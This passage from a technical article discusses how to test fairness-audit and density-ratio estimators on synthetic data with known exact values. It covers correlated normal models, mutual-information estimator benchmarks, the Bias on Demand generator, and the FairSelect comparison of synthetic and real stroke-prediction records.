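and the mean ratio for equal groups is 1.41. If the legal limit were 1.25, the model would fail, although the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.009. Logistic regression would miss the problem, because the groups' averages differ by only 0.03 and the fitted ratio would be close to 1 nearly everywhere. Even the exact ratios would usually give too low a score. Half of the excess over 1 comes from men with values above 6, and only about one man in 74,000 has a value that high. Groups that overlap by 99 per cent can therefore have the same missing-points problem as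 groups that barely overlap.

The mean ratio of this mixture has a simple formula, but most measures of a mixture do not. Czyż and colleagues estimate mutual information for mixtures by averaging the exact log ratio over random draws. Testers can make this estimate as accurate as time allows by taking more draws.

### Correlated outcomes and predictions

The noise feature in the 2025 study does not test separation on its own, because the exact separation and independence values are always equal. Correlated normal variables solve this problem and still have exact values.

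Let Y be the true outcome and S the prediction. Within each group, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ. Both means are 0 in the unprivileged group, while in the privileged group the mean outcome is μY and the mean prediction is μS. Among unprivileged people with outcome y, the prediction follows a normal curve with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². Among privileged people with the same outcome, the variance is the same and the mean is μS + ρ(y − μY). The gap between these means is μS − ρμY for every y, so separation holds exactly when μS = ρμY. Swapping the outcome and the prediction gives the condition for sufficiency, μY = ρμS.

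Each criterion now reduces to a comparison of two normal curves. The mean shifts, in standard deviations, are

- independence: μS
- separation: (μS − ρμY) / √(1 − ρ²)
- sufficiency: (μY − ρμS) / √(1 − ρ²)

Putting any of these shifts into (1 + exp(m²))/2 gives the exact mean ratio for equal groups.

Suppose men's real costs average one standard deviation higher than women's (μY = 1), men's predictions average 0.8 higher (μS = 0.8), and the correlation is 0.8. The separation gap is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so separation holds. The sufficiency gap is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and dividing by √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 gives a shift of 0.6. The mean ratios are 1.45 for independence, 1.00 for separation and 1.22 for sufficiency. The next table changes only the gap between men's and women's predictions.

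| Gap in predictions, μS | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.46 | 8.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.25 | 2.89 | 1.38 | 1 |

No row has a value of 1 for both separation and sufficiency. Both conditions can hold only if μY = ρ²μY, which requires either equal average outcomes or a perfect correlation. A method that reports perfect fairness on both criteria for any of these rows is wrong.

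Logistic regression still has an advantage here, because the log odds are a linear function of Y and S. A tester can remove this advantage without changing any of the three exact values by transforming outcomes and predictions separately, for example by taking the exponential of each.

### What research on mutual information found

Researchers who estimate mutual information between two continuous variables have faced the same problem for longer. They usually tested their methods on normal variables with correlation ρ, for which the exact value is −½ log(1 − ρ²) nats. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) built 40 tasks with known mutual information, mainly by transforming normal distributions and heavier-tailed Student distributions. For each task, they ran nine estimators on ten samples of 10,000 points.

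In this benchmark, the method closest to logistic regression is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which assumes jointly normal data. CCA was the best method on normal data and stayed accurate after mild transformations. It failed on data from a Student distribution, where variables can depend on each other through their tails even when their correlation is zero. It also failed after a "spiral" transformation, which rotates each point around the centre by an angle that grows with the square of the point's distance from the centre.

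KSG, a popular nearest-neighbour method, instead lost accuracy when few variables were related. It did well on normal data in which every variable was related to every other. When only two pairs of variables were related, it recovered about 70 per cent of the true value with five variables on each side and 10 per cent with 25. Neural networks did better on those data, but their accuracy also depended on the shape of the distribution. They were accurate up to about 5 nats on one family of normal distributions, but only up to about 2 after the spiral transformation. Czyż and colleagues conclude that tests on normal data give a "biased and overly optimistic view" of estimators.

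Their later paper used mixtures, including one whose points form an X although each variable on its own is normal. CCA detected no information in four such examples, which each contained at most 1.5 nats. KSG gave the best estimate on all four, but no method solved the hardest one. In a separate test, replacing 5 per cent of the points with outliers made CCA unreliable on otherwise normal data.

The larger benchmark in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found that no method was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than classifier-based neural networks in low dimensions and needed much less computation. Methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, performed best with many dimensions and high information, but they needed the most data.

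On correlated normal data with 64 dimensions and a true mutual information of 128 nats, a diffusion method called MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats. Foresti and colleagues then transformed each variable so that its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The estimate fell to about 50 nats. Because the dependence between the variables was the same in both tests, the drop came entirely from the shape of each variable's distribution.

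Not all of these failures would affect a fairness audit. An audit of independence has one prediction and a group label with two values, so the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. In the 2023 benchmark, most problems with a single variable on each side were easy. Failures caused by many dimensions or very high information are therefore unlikely in such an audit. CCA's failures are more relevant because they happened with few variables and little information, and had the same cause as logistic regression's failure on groups with unequal spreads.

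### Generators that build in a cause

Shifting a curve creates a disparity without specifying its cause. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) provides a generator that lets the tester choose the cause. The generator produces a yes-or-no outcome in four steps.

1. Draw each person's resources, such as salary or skill, from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. Subtract a fixed amount for members of the disadvantaged group.
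2. Draw a second attribute, such as a city zone, from a binomial distribution that depends on resources and group.
3. Combine the two into a score, subtract a further amount for the disadvantaged group and add normal noise.
4. Record a "yes" if the score is above a cut-off based on an average.

The subtracted amounts represent historical bias, in which society has made the groups unequal. The generator creates measurement bias by giving the model a distorted version of a person's resources instead of the real value. It can also leave out the resources variable, or keep mainly the poorer members of one group.

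The two causes can require different remedies, which two shifted normal curves could not show. In an example about college admissions, Baumann and colleagues first assume that test scores accurately reflect skills that social conditions have made unequal. Hiding the applicants' group from the model makes no difference, because the scores already contain the disparity. They then assume that the groups are equally skilled and the test underrates one of them. In this case, hiding the group can create unfairness, because the model cannot correct the scores without that information.

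But exact values are harder to obtain for such data. Baumann and colleagues train a random forest on the generated data, and its predictions have no density formula. A tester can still find the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance or a selection-rate gap by generating a very large number of people and counting. With a million people per group, the standard error of each group's share is at most 0.0005. Counting doesn't produce a density ratio, however, so the tester would have to estimate that reference value with the kind of method being tested. Even when the formula is known, a million points are too few to average the exact ratios accurately at the largest mean shifts.

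The semi-synthetic versions of Adult and COMPAS are a compromise, since they keep the real group sizes and still have exact rates.

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (*FairSelect*, 2026) show how far results can change between synthetic and real data. Their toolkit tests 12 techniques for reducing unfairness, alone and in combination. They based their synthetic patient records on summary statistics from a clinical dataset and gave each version a specific bias, such as distorted labels or a group with very few positive outcomes. They then applied the toolkit to a real task, predicting strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The main score was the equalized odds difference, which measures the gap in error rates between groups, so a lower score is fairer.

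| | Artificial records | Stroke prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, single techniques | −0.018 | +0.072 |
| Average change, combinations | −0.033 | +0.163 |
| Share of single-technique runs that reduced the gap | Not reported | 22.3% |
| Share of combined runs that reduced the gap | Not reported | 26.2% |

The techniques reduced unfairness on average on the artificial records, and combinations reduced it more than single techniques, but both increased it on average on the real records. The comparison somewhat favours the artificial records, because Souligne and colleagues designed each artificial dataset around the problem that a particular technique is meant to fix. The test on real records was also unusually demanding, because the test patients came from different states and later years than the training patients, and 14.8 per cent of them had strokes, compared with 7.1 per cent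 of the training patients. Some of the failure may therefore come from the change in population rather than the complexity of real records. The study is also only indirect evidence about density-ratio estimators, because it tested ways of reducing unfairness, not ways of measuring it.

### What passing or failing a simple test means

A simple test can rule a method out. If an estimator gives wrong answers on two normal curves, missing variables, unusual groups or an uncertain true value can't explain the error. But the failure rules the method out only under the conditions of the test. For example, the polynomial core's failure rules out that version of the core for widely separated groups, but not polynomial kernels in general.

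Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Logistic regression passed, yet it can miss a large difference in spread. Clipping at 0.99 also looked like a fix on the most separated synthetic groups, but its effect on real data was mixed. Passing several tests on data with different shapes, such as unequal spreads, lognormal curves and a small shifted subgroup, is stronger evidence. Even then, an auditor needs reason to think the real predictions resemble the data in one of those tests.

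An exact value also doesn't settle which criterion a model should meet. In the correlated example with a gap of 0.8, the values 1.45, 1.00 and 1.22 are all correct, and the insurer could use them to defend its model as fair or a critic to argue that it isn't. Baumann and colleagues trace such disagreements to assumptions about the world. Under "what you see is what you get", measured differences between groups are real and can justify different decisions. Under "we are all equal", the differences come from biased measurement, and decisions should not reproduce them. In the admissions example, either a real difference or biased measurement would give one group lower test scores, so the scores alone can't show which view is right.
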